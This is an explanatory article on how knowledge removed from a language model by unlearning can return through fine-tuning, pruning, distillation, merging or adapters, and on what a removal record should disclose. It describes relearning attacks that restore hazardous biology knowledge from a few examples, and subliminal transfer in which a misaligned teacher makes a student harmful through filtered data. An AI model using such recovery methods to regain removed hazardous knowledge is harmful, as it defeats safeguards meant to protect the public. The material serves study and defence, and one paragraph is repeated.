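# How removed knowledge can return to an AI model through distillation, merging and adapter reuse, and what a removal record must disclose

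## Why a model can regain knowledge after it has been removed

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece, called a token. Developers sometimes want a model to lack certain knowledge, such as how to make a virus more contagious, a private person's address or the text of a copyrighted novel. They can keep the material out of the training data, or they can change the finished model so that it no longer outputs the knowledge. Developers usually then train the model further, combine it with other models or attach extra parts to it, and any of these steps can bring the knowledge back.

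A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into a prediction. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment in training. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model processes a huge body of text in batches, and the training software adjusts the weights after each batch to make later predictions slightly better. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions paired with good answers.

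*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of removal methods, describes knowledge as spread over many weights and entangled with other knowledge that uses the same ones. A developer therefore cannot look up a fact and delete it as they would an entry in a database.

### Filtering and unlearning

Filtering removes unwanted material from the training data before pretraining starts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology that could help someone build a weapon. They listed key terms and, in the strict version, dropped every document that contained two or more of them, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. They then trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch and saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

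A filtered control is a model trained from the start without the unwanted material. Researchers use it as the standard of real absence when they judge other removal methods, and some papers call it an oracle. The control can still have some of the knowledge if the filter misses material. When Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic filtered weapons information out of pretraining data, accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random baseline, so the removal was only partial.

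Filtering has to happen before pretraining, and few developers can afford to pretrain a large model again each time they find something to remove. Unlearning is the cheaper alternative: changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge. The model as it was before the change is the original model. The developer needs a forget set, which is a collection of examples representing the knowledge to remove, and a retain set representing what the model must keep. One common recipe, gradient difference, looks for weights that minimise

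L_retain − λ · L_forget

where each L is the model's prediction error on that set and λ sets how hard to push. Training lowers the error on the retain set and raises it on the forget set. Another widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), works inside the network. When the model reads forget-set text, RMU steers its internal signals towards a random direction, and it holds the signals steady on retain-set text.

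### Suppression and removal

A model that fails questions about the forget set after unlearning may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have the knowledge but no longer express it. Shankar and colleagues distinguish three depths of unlearning. In behavioural suppression, the answers no longer appear under ordinary prompts. In representation-level attenuation, the internal traces are weaker but partly recoverable. In true forgetting, the model is equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. They found no method that achieves true forgetting. How much this matters depends on why the knowledge was removed. By their account, suppression can be enough to stop a model reciting copyrighted text to people who can only send it prompts, while hazardous knowledge calls for true forgetting.

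Unlearning can leave much of the targeted knowledge in a model's weights, where a little fine-tuning can make it usable again. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-choice questions on dangerous biology. The original model scored 64.4%. Unlearning with RMU lowered the score to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on five examples from the forget set then raised the score to 62.4%. Five examples cannot plausibly teach the answers to hundreds of questions, so most of the recovered knowledge must have been in the weights all along. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on ten examples from the retain set, which by construction left out the hazardous material, raised its score to 61.6%. With a second unlearning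 method, negative preference optimization, the score recovered only to 47.4% after fine-tuning on five forget-set examples.

Knowledge removed with newer methods can also return. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) compares a new method with RMU and one other older method on the same model. All three cut the score from 64.3% to about 30%, but 200 steps of fine-tuning, with eight text samples per step, restored nearly all of the lost performance. Ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to do this for the two older methods. The new method resisted Wikipedia text better, but training on harmless biology papers restored the performance. A developer might easily do this much training for unrelated reasons, and McKinney and colleagues include developers who keep training their own models among those at risk. As a partial remedy, they suggest saving the change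 in weights that the unlearning made and adding it again after later training, which lowers the score once more.

The evidence on unrelated text is mixed. *Beyond Forgetting*, a 2026 study of variants of representation misdirection that used the same hazard tests, reports that a few samples related to the forget set fully restored the knowledge but unrelated samples did not.

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a study of variants of representation misdirection, found that a few samples related to the forget set fully restored the knowledge, while unrelated samples did not.

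 Text close to the removed subject is thus the reliable trigger, and unrelated text is an occasional one.

A model can retain knowledge in its weights even when its outputs show almost no sign of it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean, treating Korean as the knowledge to remove, and a filtered control on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the control's outputs until almost no difference remained, and did the same with a randomly initialised model. When they fine-tuned all three on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned the language far faster than the other two. A later post about the work, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, explains that its weights already encoded the capability. Knowledge may therefore be suppressed rather than removed even if a model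 scores low on tests or its outputs match those of a filtered control. Researchers distinguish suppression from removal with a relearning test, which measures how fast the knowledge comes back under brief fine-tuning.

### Dormant and reimported knowledge

Knowledge can return to a model in two ways, which call for different precautions. A later step can reactivate dormant knowledge that is still in the weights, or it can reimport knowledge missing from the weights from another model that has it.

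The clearest evidence that removed knowledge can lie dormant comes from small image classifiers, because retraining them from scratch takes little enough compute to provide an exact control. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made such classifiers unlearn a set of unusual images (the forget set), and accuracy on those images fell to around 50%. For many of the unlearning methods, fine-tuning on only the remaining images brought it back to nearly 100%. A classifier retrained from scratch without the forget set stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning. When the forget set contained typical images, this difference disappeared, because a classifier can recognise those from similar examples anyway. Siddiqui and colleagues also found that unlearned models were easiest to restore when their weights were close to the original model's.

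Removed knowledge can return without further training. Developers often prune a model, setting its smallest weights to zero to make it cheaper to run. In the post *reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, a model unlearned with gradient difference gave the forget-set answers a probability of 0.028. Pruning 20% of its weights raised that to 0.979, compared with 0.104 for a filtered control. The model's general usefulness score also rose, from 0.465 to 0.637, so a developer who checked only that score would have thought the pruning had succeeded.

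Filtering protects well against reawakening because it leaves little knowledge to reawaken. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on Wikipedia text and saw no rise in hazardous knowledge. The models were also substantially resistant to up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the hazardous biology itself.

A filtered model can still acquire what it lacks, either from its prompt or through later training. The same models answered hazard questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. For *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of a training corpus and pretrained models of up to about one billion weights on the rest. After pretraining on roughly 20 billion tokens, their largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. Predicting medical prose is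 easier than answering hazard questions, and these models are small, so the result does not contradict the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured.

Removed knowledge can return through data or through weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher), and a teacher that still has the knowledge can pass it on. In merging, a developer combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them, and one of those models may never have gone through the removal. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model and stored in its own file. If a developer attaches it to a cleaned model, it may carry over some knowledge from the model it was trained on. Even a perfectly filtered model is exposed to all three. Its resistance to fine-tuning does little to protect it from a merge, which changes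 the weights directly.

### An example: M0, M1 and the release

The following pipeline is invented, and its numbers are illustrative. A developer has an original model, M0, that scores 64% on a four-choice hazard test where guessing gives 25%. The developer applies unlearning and obtains M1, which scores 28%. The public release is built from M1 in three further steps:

1. The developer fine-tunes M1 on instruction data, meaning requests with model answers, that M0 wrote.
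2. The developer averages the resulting weights with a checkpoint saved before the unlearning.
3. The developer attaches a mathematics adapter trained on M0.

Developers have ordinary reasons for each step. M0 is already available and writes good answers, and Lee and colleagues note that developers already use distillation routinely to cut running costs. Averaging can repair general skills that fine-tuning has damaged. *Model Merging* (2026) describes it as common practice to combine a fine-tuned model with its base for this purpose. Reusing the adapter avoids training another one.

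The lineage of a release is all the models and generated datasets that contributed weights or training examples to it. Here the release has four lines of descent. The first runs from M0 through the unlearning to M1 and on to the release. The second runs from M0 to the instruction data, which contributes training examples to the release. The third comes from the older checkpoint, whose weights are added at the averaging step. The fourth comes from the adapter, which is added last and whose weights were fitted to M0. Only the first line passes through the unlearning.

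In a removal record, a developer states what was removed, how, and what was done to the model before and after. Suppose the developer ends the record for this release at the unlearning step, reporting that it removed hazardous biology and that the test score fell from 64% to 28%. That is true of M1, but the public receives a different model, and a reader would naturally take the 28% to describe the public one. Retesting the release would correct the figure but would not show whether a low score meant removal or suppression, or which step had caused a high one. To judge the release, the reader needs the record to cover the instruction data, the average and the adapter as well. The first thing to check is which model wrote the instruction data.

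## Checking the teacher when a model is trained by distillation

In the invented pipeline, the developer fine-tuned M1 on instruction data generated by M0. That makes M0 a teacher and M1 a student, even if the developer recorded the step as instruction tuning rather than distillation. How much of M0's knowledge can reach M1 depends on what the developer passes between them.

### What passes from teacher to student

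At every position in a text, a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In soft distillation, the developer trains the student to reproduce the teacher's full set of probabilities. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ P_teacher(i) × log [P_teacher(i) / P_student(i)]

The sum runs over every token i in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce it.

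Suppose a developer wants to keep a model from containing the name of the town where a protected witness lives. The text so far is "The witness now lives in", and the vocabulary has only three tokens for simplicity. The numbers are invented.

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| hiding | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Leeds | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.18 × log 1.8 = 0.106 |
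| York | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 × log 0.2 = −0.032 |

The contributions add up to a loss of 0.074. Both models would usually write "hiding", so someone who compared only their most likely answers would see no difference. But training lowers the loss by moving the student's probability from York to Leeds. The student ends with a nine-to-one preference for "Leeds", the right town, even if that word never appears in the training text.

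Developers often first flatten the probabilities by dividing the models' raw scores by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities become 0.61, 0.29 and 0.10, so the less likely tokens have more influence on the student.

In hard distillation, the student trains on text the teacher wrote, without receiving the teacher's probabilities. Developers use it when they can reach the teacher only through a service that returns text. The instruction data in the example was made this way. If the teacher always chose its most likely token, its text would contain "hiding" every time and the student would learn nothing about Leeds. If it instead sampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities, about 18 completions in 100 would name the town. A checker can search this text for the removed subject, but some traits pass through data with no visible connection to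 them, as discussed in the next section.

The teacher's text may also contain pieces of its own training data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that open models readily repeat examples from their later training stages, often with small changes. They concluded that distilling from a model is partly training on its original dataset. Matching by wording would have found at most a tenth of the repeats that matching by meaning found. A checker who looks only for exact passages from the forget set will therefore miss close variants.

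A developer can also use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher's probabilities are used to grade each token. The only text to search afterwards is the student's own, and a search for the removed subject may find nothing even though the teacher's probabilities shaped every update. But a student that never writes about the subject probably receives little correction on it.

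On-policy methods often use the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the two models in the formula. Ordinary KL heavily penalises a student for giving little probability to a token that has a high probability in the teacher's distribution. Reverse KL mainly penalises a student for giving high probability to tokens that have a low probability in the teacher's distribution, so the student can leave out some of the teacher's alternatives with a smaller penalty.

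### A clean teacher and the student's starting weights

A student can retain removed knowledge even if its teacher never had it. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, a bilingual model copied an English-only control model and then relearned Korean quickly.

The models in that experiment had about 100 million weights and trained on one billion tokens of each language they were given. A parallel experiment on arithmetic used models with about 300 million weights. The forget set was multiplication and division, and the retain set was addition and subtraction. Both sets included equations and short word problems. The control model in this experiment trained on English text instead of multiplication and division.

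In both settings, one student started from the original model's weights and another from random weights, and each learned to match the control's probabilities on the retained and the removed material. Lee and colleagues then ran the relearning test for 500 steps, measuring performance every five steps. They repeated the test at ten learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights, and drew the relearning curve from the best result at each measurement, since an attacker could choose the rate. For both Korean and arithmetic, only the student that started from the original weights relearned much faster than the control. The models ranked in the same order at every learning rate.

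This is probably because distillation corrects only the student's outputs. Once they match the teacher's, the loss is close to zero and training barely changes the weights, whatever they still encode. A student that starts from random weights has no knowledge of Korean, and it doesn't gain any from a teacher without Korean.

A developer who needs unlearning rarely has a filtered control, so Lee and colleagues tested whether an unlearned model could serve as the teacher instead. They unlearned the original model with gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which pushes the model to give every token equal probability on the forget set. MaxEnt raised the prediction error on Korean from 3.5 to between 11.3 and 12.4, depending on the learning rate, and raised the error on English by about 1% at most. They then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialised student of the same size.

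The students relearned much more slowly than their unlearned teachers, in some cases nearly as slowly as the filtered control. The distillation text was unlabelled pretraining data that still included the removed material, but in soft distillation the student learns to predict the teacher's probabilities, and the text only supplies the context. An unlearned teacher's probabilities on Korean text contain little that would help a student learn Korean. This protection would disappear if the developer also trained the student to predict the actual next token in the same text.

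The quality of the unlearning limited the result. In arithmetic, RMU gave the weakest protection and also produced a poor teacher, which kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% of multiplications and divisions right. The MaxEnt teacher scored 80% and 1.3%.

A separate experiment in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) shows how much relearning curves can differ. A model unlearned with RMU regained the performance of an unfiltered model within 50 fine-tuning steps, which included 13 million tokens of removed material. A strictly filtered model needed 350 steps and 92 million tokens.

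### Damaging the weights before distilling

Starting a student from random weights means paying for something close to a second pretraining. Lee and colleagues looked for a cheaper compromise and called it UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. The developer first unlearns the original model, which gives a suppressed teacher. A copy of the teacher becomes the student after the developer has damaged its weights:

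θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

Here θ_suppressed is the unlearned model's weights, and N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network. The mixing coefficient α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the unlearned model to discard, and β scales the noise. The student is an exact copy of the teacher when α is 0, and a new random network when α and β are both 1. Finally, the developer distils the teacher into the damaged copy. In the language and arithmetic experiments, this repair stopped when the student had regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or after one pass through the pretraining data.

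Damaging the model more made it more resistant to relearning, but repairing it took more compute. For Korean, α = 0.2 already helped noticeably, and resistance then rose roughly in proportion to the compute. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55 for a meaningful gain. The noise scale β mattered much less. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as resistant as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

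UNDO's results were weaker on a realistic model, Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion weights. Lee and colleagues tested it on the biology and cybersecurity parts of the WMDP hazard benchmark, and UNDO slowed relearning in every configuration. However, the model scored 4.88% lower on average on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and usefulness. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining corpus contained. They had also set α at just 0.25. The 60–80% figure therefore applies only to small models with sharply separated forget sets, and quoting it for a production model would require a new test.

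These experiments show that a student's starting weights matter as much in a removal record as the teacher's identity. "Distilled from a filtered model" could describe a student about as resistant as the control or one that recovers the knowledge in a few steps. "Treated with UNDO" is also incomplete without the value of α and the amount of distillation text.

### A teacher that still has the knowledge

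Some unlearning methods deliberately use the original model as the teacher. In *DUET* (2026), Zhong, Yang and Zhu prompted the original model to respond as if it had never known the Harry Potter books. They then trained a copy of the same model, without the prompt, to reproduce the prompted model's raw scores for its most likely tokens. For a question about the books, training changed the copy's top candidates from names in the story to openings of refusals, such as "Unfortunately".

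The teacher in DUET has all its knowledge intact, and only the prompt makes it safe to imitate. If a developer dropped the prompt from a later run, the same teacher would pass on the knowledge that was meant to be removed. If a record names the teacher but omits its prompt and settings, a reader cannot know whether the prompt was used. The student also starts from the original weights. Zhong and colleagues report that it resists prompts designed to recover the knowledge, but the matching experiment by Lee and colleagues is a reason to also fine-tune such a student briefly and check whether the knowledge returns.

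Another precaution is to edit the teacher's outputs before training the student on them. *Toward Efficient Data-Free Unlearning* (2024) does this for image classifiers by lowering the teacher's score for the forgotten class to the minimum and spreading the difference evenly over the other classes. This works well when the unwanted knowledge has its own output, such as the class "cat". A language model has no separate output for knowledge of biology, which it expresses through ordinary words that it also needs for other subjects.

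Without such a precaution, a teacher's probabilities can convey a category that the developer has filtered out of the examples. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits and then distilled it into a smaller student network without showing the student any 3s. The student still recognised 87% of the 3s in the test, missing 133 of 1,010. It missed only 14 after they adjusted one number to correct its tendency to answer "3" too rarely. The teacher had given each of the other digits some probability of being a 3, and the student could learn what a 3 looks like from these probabilities.

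Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, found something similar with coloured digits. They trained the teacher on several versions of the digit images and the student on only the plain version, yet the student took on the teacher's behaviour on coloured digits. Both experiments used small image classifiers with ten possible answers. The results show that filtering the examples is not always enough, but they can't be used to estimate how much hazardous biology a student would learn from a language model's probabilities on unrelated text.

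### What students inherit from a teacher's training text

For language models, most of the evidence concerns text that the teacher memorised. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion weights on a million passages from the web. They used the same passages to train two models with 1.4 billion weights each. The baseline trained on the passages directly, and the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities on them. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if a model, given its first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly.

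The teacher had memorised 0.33% of the passages, the baseline 0.17% and the student 0.07%. The student reproduced 18, or about 0.9%, of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the baseline had not. Nearly all the passages the student memorised were simple, repetitive ones that the teacher and the baseline had memorised too.

Borkar and colleagues attribute the reduction in memorisation to the training loss. Ordinary training pushes a model to give high probability to the exact next token, even in a passage too complex for a small model to predict. Soft distillation lets the student remain uncertain where it cannot match the teacher's confidence. Raising the temperature reduced memorisation further.

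With hard distillation, the student's overall rate was also 0.07%, but it reproduced 50 passages that only the teacher had memorised, 2.7 times as many as with soft distillation. These passages matter most here because a small model was unlikely to memorise them without the teacher. Fifty in a million is a low rate, but one of those passages could be the address that the developer promised to remove.

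In the OLMo-2 family, 13% of the passages the student memorised were inherited, meaning the teacher had memorised them but the baseline had not. In Qwen-3, the share was 27%.

Singh (2025), in *From Teacher to Student*, measured much higher rates on a small set of instructions and answers. The teacher, a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, reproduced 65.4% of the sampled answers exactly. Singh then trained smaller GPT-2 models on the same data, directly or by distillation:

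| Size of the smaller model | Direct fine-tuning | Soft distillation | Hard distillation | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760 million | 52.3% | 47.2% | 31.5% | 9.0% |
| 360 million | 43.3% | 14.0% | 13.4% | 7.5% |
| 120 million | 33.0% | 10.0% | 12.9% | 6.0% |

Distillation reduced memorisation at every size, but by very different amounts. The largest student trained with the soft method memorised almost as much as a model trained directly, so a developer cannot assume that a model memorised much less just because it was distilled.

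### Why some studies still find a leak

Both studies trained the student on the same text as the teacher, so their results compare distillation with direct training on that text. They don't show that an uncleaned teacher is safe. A removal record needs a comparison with a model that never had the text.

Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) came closer to that comparison in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*. They split 11,000 instruction examples into two halves with no duplicates between them, trained the teacher on one (the private half) and used the other to distill it into a student. They then tried membership inference, guessing from the student alone whether an example had been in the private half. They scored the guesses by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a private example above an unused one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores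 1.

None of the six distillation methods prevented the attack, whose best AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.83 across methods. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the loss, ordinary KL leaked the most and reverse KL the least. Larger students leaked more than smaller ones. Replacing the fixed distillation text with text the student wrote raised the AUC from 0.69 to 0.76 for one model and from 0.76 to 0.83 for another, so on-policy distillation is not safe merely because the teacher writes none of the text.

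The leak is much less useful against any particular person. When Zhang and colleagues set the attacks to wrongly flag 5% of unused examples, the attacks correctly identified only 7.35% of the private ones on average from the largest GPT-2 student. Detecting that a sentence was among the private examples also doesn't show that the student knows it, because the student may assign the sentence a slightly higher probability than it otherwise would without being able to produce it.

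Zhang and colleagues also found some verbatim inheritance. For 11.35% of the samples, the student reproduced as many tokens as the teacher, up to a limit of 32, though the number of tokens reproduced can be small. Classification tasks and questions about a supplied passage showed the most memorisation but had some of the lowest membership scores, so neither test can replace the other.

The findings are compatible because distillation usually passes on less of a text than direct training would, but can still leave a trace of text that the student never received. Hard distillation adds the risk that the teacher will write out its private examples in the distillation data. Zhang and colleagues say this is why training on the teacher's text leaked the most at low false-alarm rates.

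Filtering the distillation text can help even when the teacher has not been cleaned. Borkar and colleagues removed the 706 passages that their student had memorised and distilled again from the same teacher. The new student memorised four passages, none of them among the original 706. Filtering worked better here than the experiment with the missing threes would suggest, probably because an exact sequence of 50 tokens is far harder to infer from other text than the shape of a digit. The result does not show whether the student could still answer questions about what the removed passages said, which is the ability that matters for hazardous knowledge.

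### Missing direct tests

A direct test would distill a teacher that still has the removed knowledge into a student that lacks it, using prompts that avoid the removed subject. A second such student, trained on the same prompts by a teacher that also lacks the knowledge, would show how much of it returns through the training itself. No such experiment appears to have been published for language models.

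The nearest study comes from education research. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) wanted a model that behaves like a beginner, so that people can practise teaching it. They made Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, unlearn Python programming concepts. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from about 85% to below 50% at the stronger unlearning settings. DeepSeek-V3.2, which still had its programming knowledge, then explained the unlearned model's mistakes, and Song and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned model on the dialogue.

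Accuracy rose again at every level of unlearning. This confirms that a knowledgeable model can restore removed knowledge through text that openly discusses it. But the experiment had no filtered control, so some of the recovery may have come from dormant knowledge in Mistral's weights. The teacher was also unrelated to Mistral, and the training did not use its probabilities.

In such cases, there is a serious possibility that the knowledge was dormant in the student's weights rather than supplied by the teacher. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) describes a model that became worse at general question answering after unlearning a set of news articles. The researchers then fine-tuned it on Magpie-Pro, a public collection of instructions and answers written by another model. This restored its general ability, but also its knowledge of the articles. Since the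 collection was unlikely to contain those articles, the researchers concluded that the knowledge had remained in the weights. Someone who saw only the scores before and after fine-tuning might have wrongly concluded that it came from the model that wrote the collection.

For now, the strength of the evidence depends on what the teacher supplied. Teacher-written text about the removed subject should count as a likely way for the knowledge to return, like any other training text on the subject. So should the teacher's probabilities on text about the subject, since they convey at least as much as the text the teacher would have written. For probabilities on unrelated text, the evidence is limited to image classifiers and faint statistical traces, so the record should describe that risk as unmeasured.

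### Following a deletion from teacher to student

A developer may also remove something from a teacher after using it to train a student. This removal does not change the student. Unless the developer planned for a later removal, the only certain remedy is to regenerate the outputs with the cleaned teacher and retrain the student on them.

*Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning for Distillation* (Quan, Li and Montana, 2025) proposes a way to limit the retraining. It builds on SISA, which splits the training data into separate shards, trains a small model on each and combines the models' predictions. SISA also saves checkpoints during training. To delete an example, the developer goes back to the checkpoint saved before the affected model first trained on it and retrains only that model from there. The result is equivalent to never having used the example.

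Ordinary distillation breaks this separation, because every part of the student learns from the combined predictions of the whole teacher. Quan and colleagues' method, PURGE, restores it by assigning each part of the teacher to exactly one part of the student. Where several teacher parts share a student part, they join the teaching one at a time. The student part learns its first portion of data from one teacher part, the next portion from two together, and so on. A deletion then proceeds as follows:

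1. The developer retrains the teacher part that had used the deleted example.
2. The developer regenerates the teacher's predictions for every portion of student data that this part helped to label.
3. The matching student part returns to the checkpoint saved before the first of those portions.
4. The developer retrains that student part from there on the new predictions, and leaves the other student parts alone.

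With N student parts, PURGE is at least N times as fast as retraining the whole student. In a test with 32 teacher parts and 32 student parts, it was up to about 32 times as fast. Accuracy hardly dropped. On handwritten digits, PURGE scored 97.16%, compared with 97.08% for a student taught by the whole teacher.

PURGE has little immediate use for large language models. Quan and colleagues tested it only on image classifiers, and the teacher reached only 30.5% accuracy on the hardest of their three datasets. The developer has to divide both models before training, so the method cannot repair a teacher that was trained as a single network. It also works best when the deletion covers only a few examples. Hazardous biology scattered through a web corpus would probably appear in every shard, and the developer would then have to retrain nearly everything.

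A list of which teacher versions produced which datasets, and which students trained on those datasets, is useful at any scale. With it, a developer can at least find every model that a later deletion should cover.

### Questions to ask about a teacher

A checker should ask the following questions about every model that supplied text, probabilities or grades. If the developer cannot name the model, the checker will need the methods in a later section for finding an undisclosed parent.

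1. **Which exact checkpoint was the teacher, and had it gone through this removal?** A product name is not enough, because M0 and M1 may share one. If the teacher had itself learned from another model, the same questions apply to that model.
2. **What prompt and settings did the teacher run with?** In a method such as DUET, the prompt is the only thing that keeps the knowledge out of the teacher's answers. The temperature also affects what the student receives.
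3. **What did the student receive?** The developer should say whether it was text, full probabilities or grades on the student's own writing, and whether the data still exists for inspection.
4. **Did the prompts or the text touch the removed subject?** The answer should explain how the developer searched, since a search for exact wording misses paraphrases.
5. **What weights did the student start from?** In the example, M1 started from weights that had once held the knowledge and may still do so, and its teacher was M0. Even a clean teacher would have left the first of these problems in place.
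6. **Has anyone removed anything from the teacher since?** If so, the developer should say which students it had already taught and what happened to them.

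## Checking generated training data for traits that filters miss

Even if the developer in the example deletes every passage about biology from the instruction data that M0 wrote, the remaining text can still change M1 in ways unrelated to its subject matter. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher's trait from generated data that has no visible connection with the trait. Most experiments have involved preferences and habits, but whoever keeps the removal record needs to know whether knowledge can transfer the same way.

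### The number-sequence experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) first described the effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They gave a language model, the teacher, a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's request) telling it that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. A filter discarded the 23% to 38% of answers that contained anything except numbers in the required format, and 10,000 of the rest became the training data. The student started as a copy of the same model without the system prompt.

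After training on the numbers, students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), which summarises the version *Nature* published in April 2026. Students of a teacher with no favourite named the same animals or trees 12% of the time, so training on numbers does not by itself explain the preference.

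Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a misaligned teacher, meaning one that tends to give harmful answers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still became harmful. It also became harmful when the researchers used the teacher's written reasoning on mathematics problems and kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. Students of well-behaved teachers did not become harmful.

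A careless filter could have explained these results, so the researchers looked for traces of the traits in the filtered data. They asked language models to classify it, gave models examples to learn from, and read many of the sequences themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the traits.

Ordinary prose can carry such signals too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model with a strong preference for a particular animal to paraphrase existing text, and discarded paraphrases that strayed from the original meaning. Training student models on the rest raised their preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it. A filter based on meaning would have passed all of this text or predicted the opposite effect.

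In the number experiments, the trait usually failed to pass between different base models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed GPT-4.1 nano students but not students based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o affected each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) attributes this pattern to meaningless connections inside a network. The teacher's preference for owls happens to shift its choice of numbers, and learning those numbers shifts a student towards owls only if the student has the same accidental connections. M0 and M1 are about as closely related as two models can be.

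### Why imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the teacher and student started from the same weights, a single small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. This holds for any inputs the developer uses, even random noise.

A simplified version shows why. Let Δ be the teacher's weights minus the student's weights. Let J be a table, known as the Jacobian, that lists how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. If the two models are close, then

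teacher's outputs − student's outputs ≈ JΔ

Suppose training reduces the squared difference between the outputs. One step, with a small positive learning rate η, changes the student's weights by

step ≈ η Jᵀ(JΔ)

where Jᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying the step by Δ, weight by weight, and adding up the results gives their inner product, which is positive when the step goes at least partly in the direction of Δ:

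step · Δ ≈ η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The right-hand side is a squared length, so it cannot be negative. It is zero only when JΔ is zero, that is, when the difference in weights has no effect on the outputs used for training. KL divergence gives a result with the same sign. With hard distillation, the argument holds only on average over many sampled texts.

The theorem covers one training step, but real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, examined the later steps using a digit classifier designed by Cloud and colleagues. The network has one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify handwritten digits with the first ten. The student started with the same random weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three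 extra outputs on images of random noise. Although it never trained on digit images or the digit outputs, the student classified 55% of test digits correctly on average over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

Each training step moved the student only slightly, if at all, towards the teacher's skill. The steps had an average similarity of 0.0075 to the direction that improves digit recognition, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. But the similarity was positive on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed that small component whenever it was positive, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. A developer who watched only the training loss would have seen no difference between the two students.

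### What the theorem implies for M1

M1 is M0 plus the change that unlearning made, so if M0 is the teacher and M1 the student, Δ is that change in reverse. A small training step on M0's outputs, on any subject, should therefore either undo a little of the unlearning or have no effect on it. This is an inference from the theorem, and no experiment appears to have measured it on an unlearned language model. The inference also depends on M0 and M1 having similar weights. Siddiqui and colleagues found that unlearned image classifiers were easiest to restore when their weights were similar to the original model's, though they used ordinary fine-tuning.

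Moving towards M0 need not restore a fact. Imagine a model with two weights. The first affects everything the model writes, and the second affects only its answers about a certain virus. Unlearning changed both, and the numbers here are invented:

| | First weight | Second weight | Distance from M0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 minus M1 before training | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| After one step on text about cooking | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
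| After training until the cooking outputs match | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

M1 moves closer to M0 throughout, as the theorem predicts, but the weight that matters for the virus never changes because cooking text contains no information about it.

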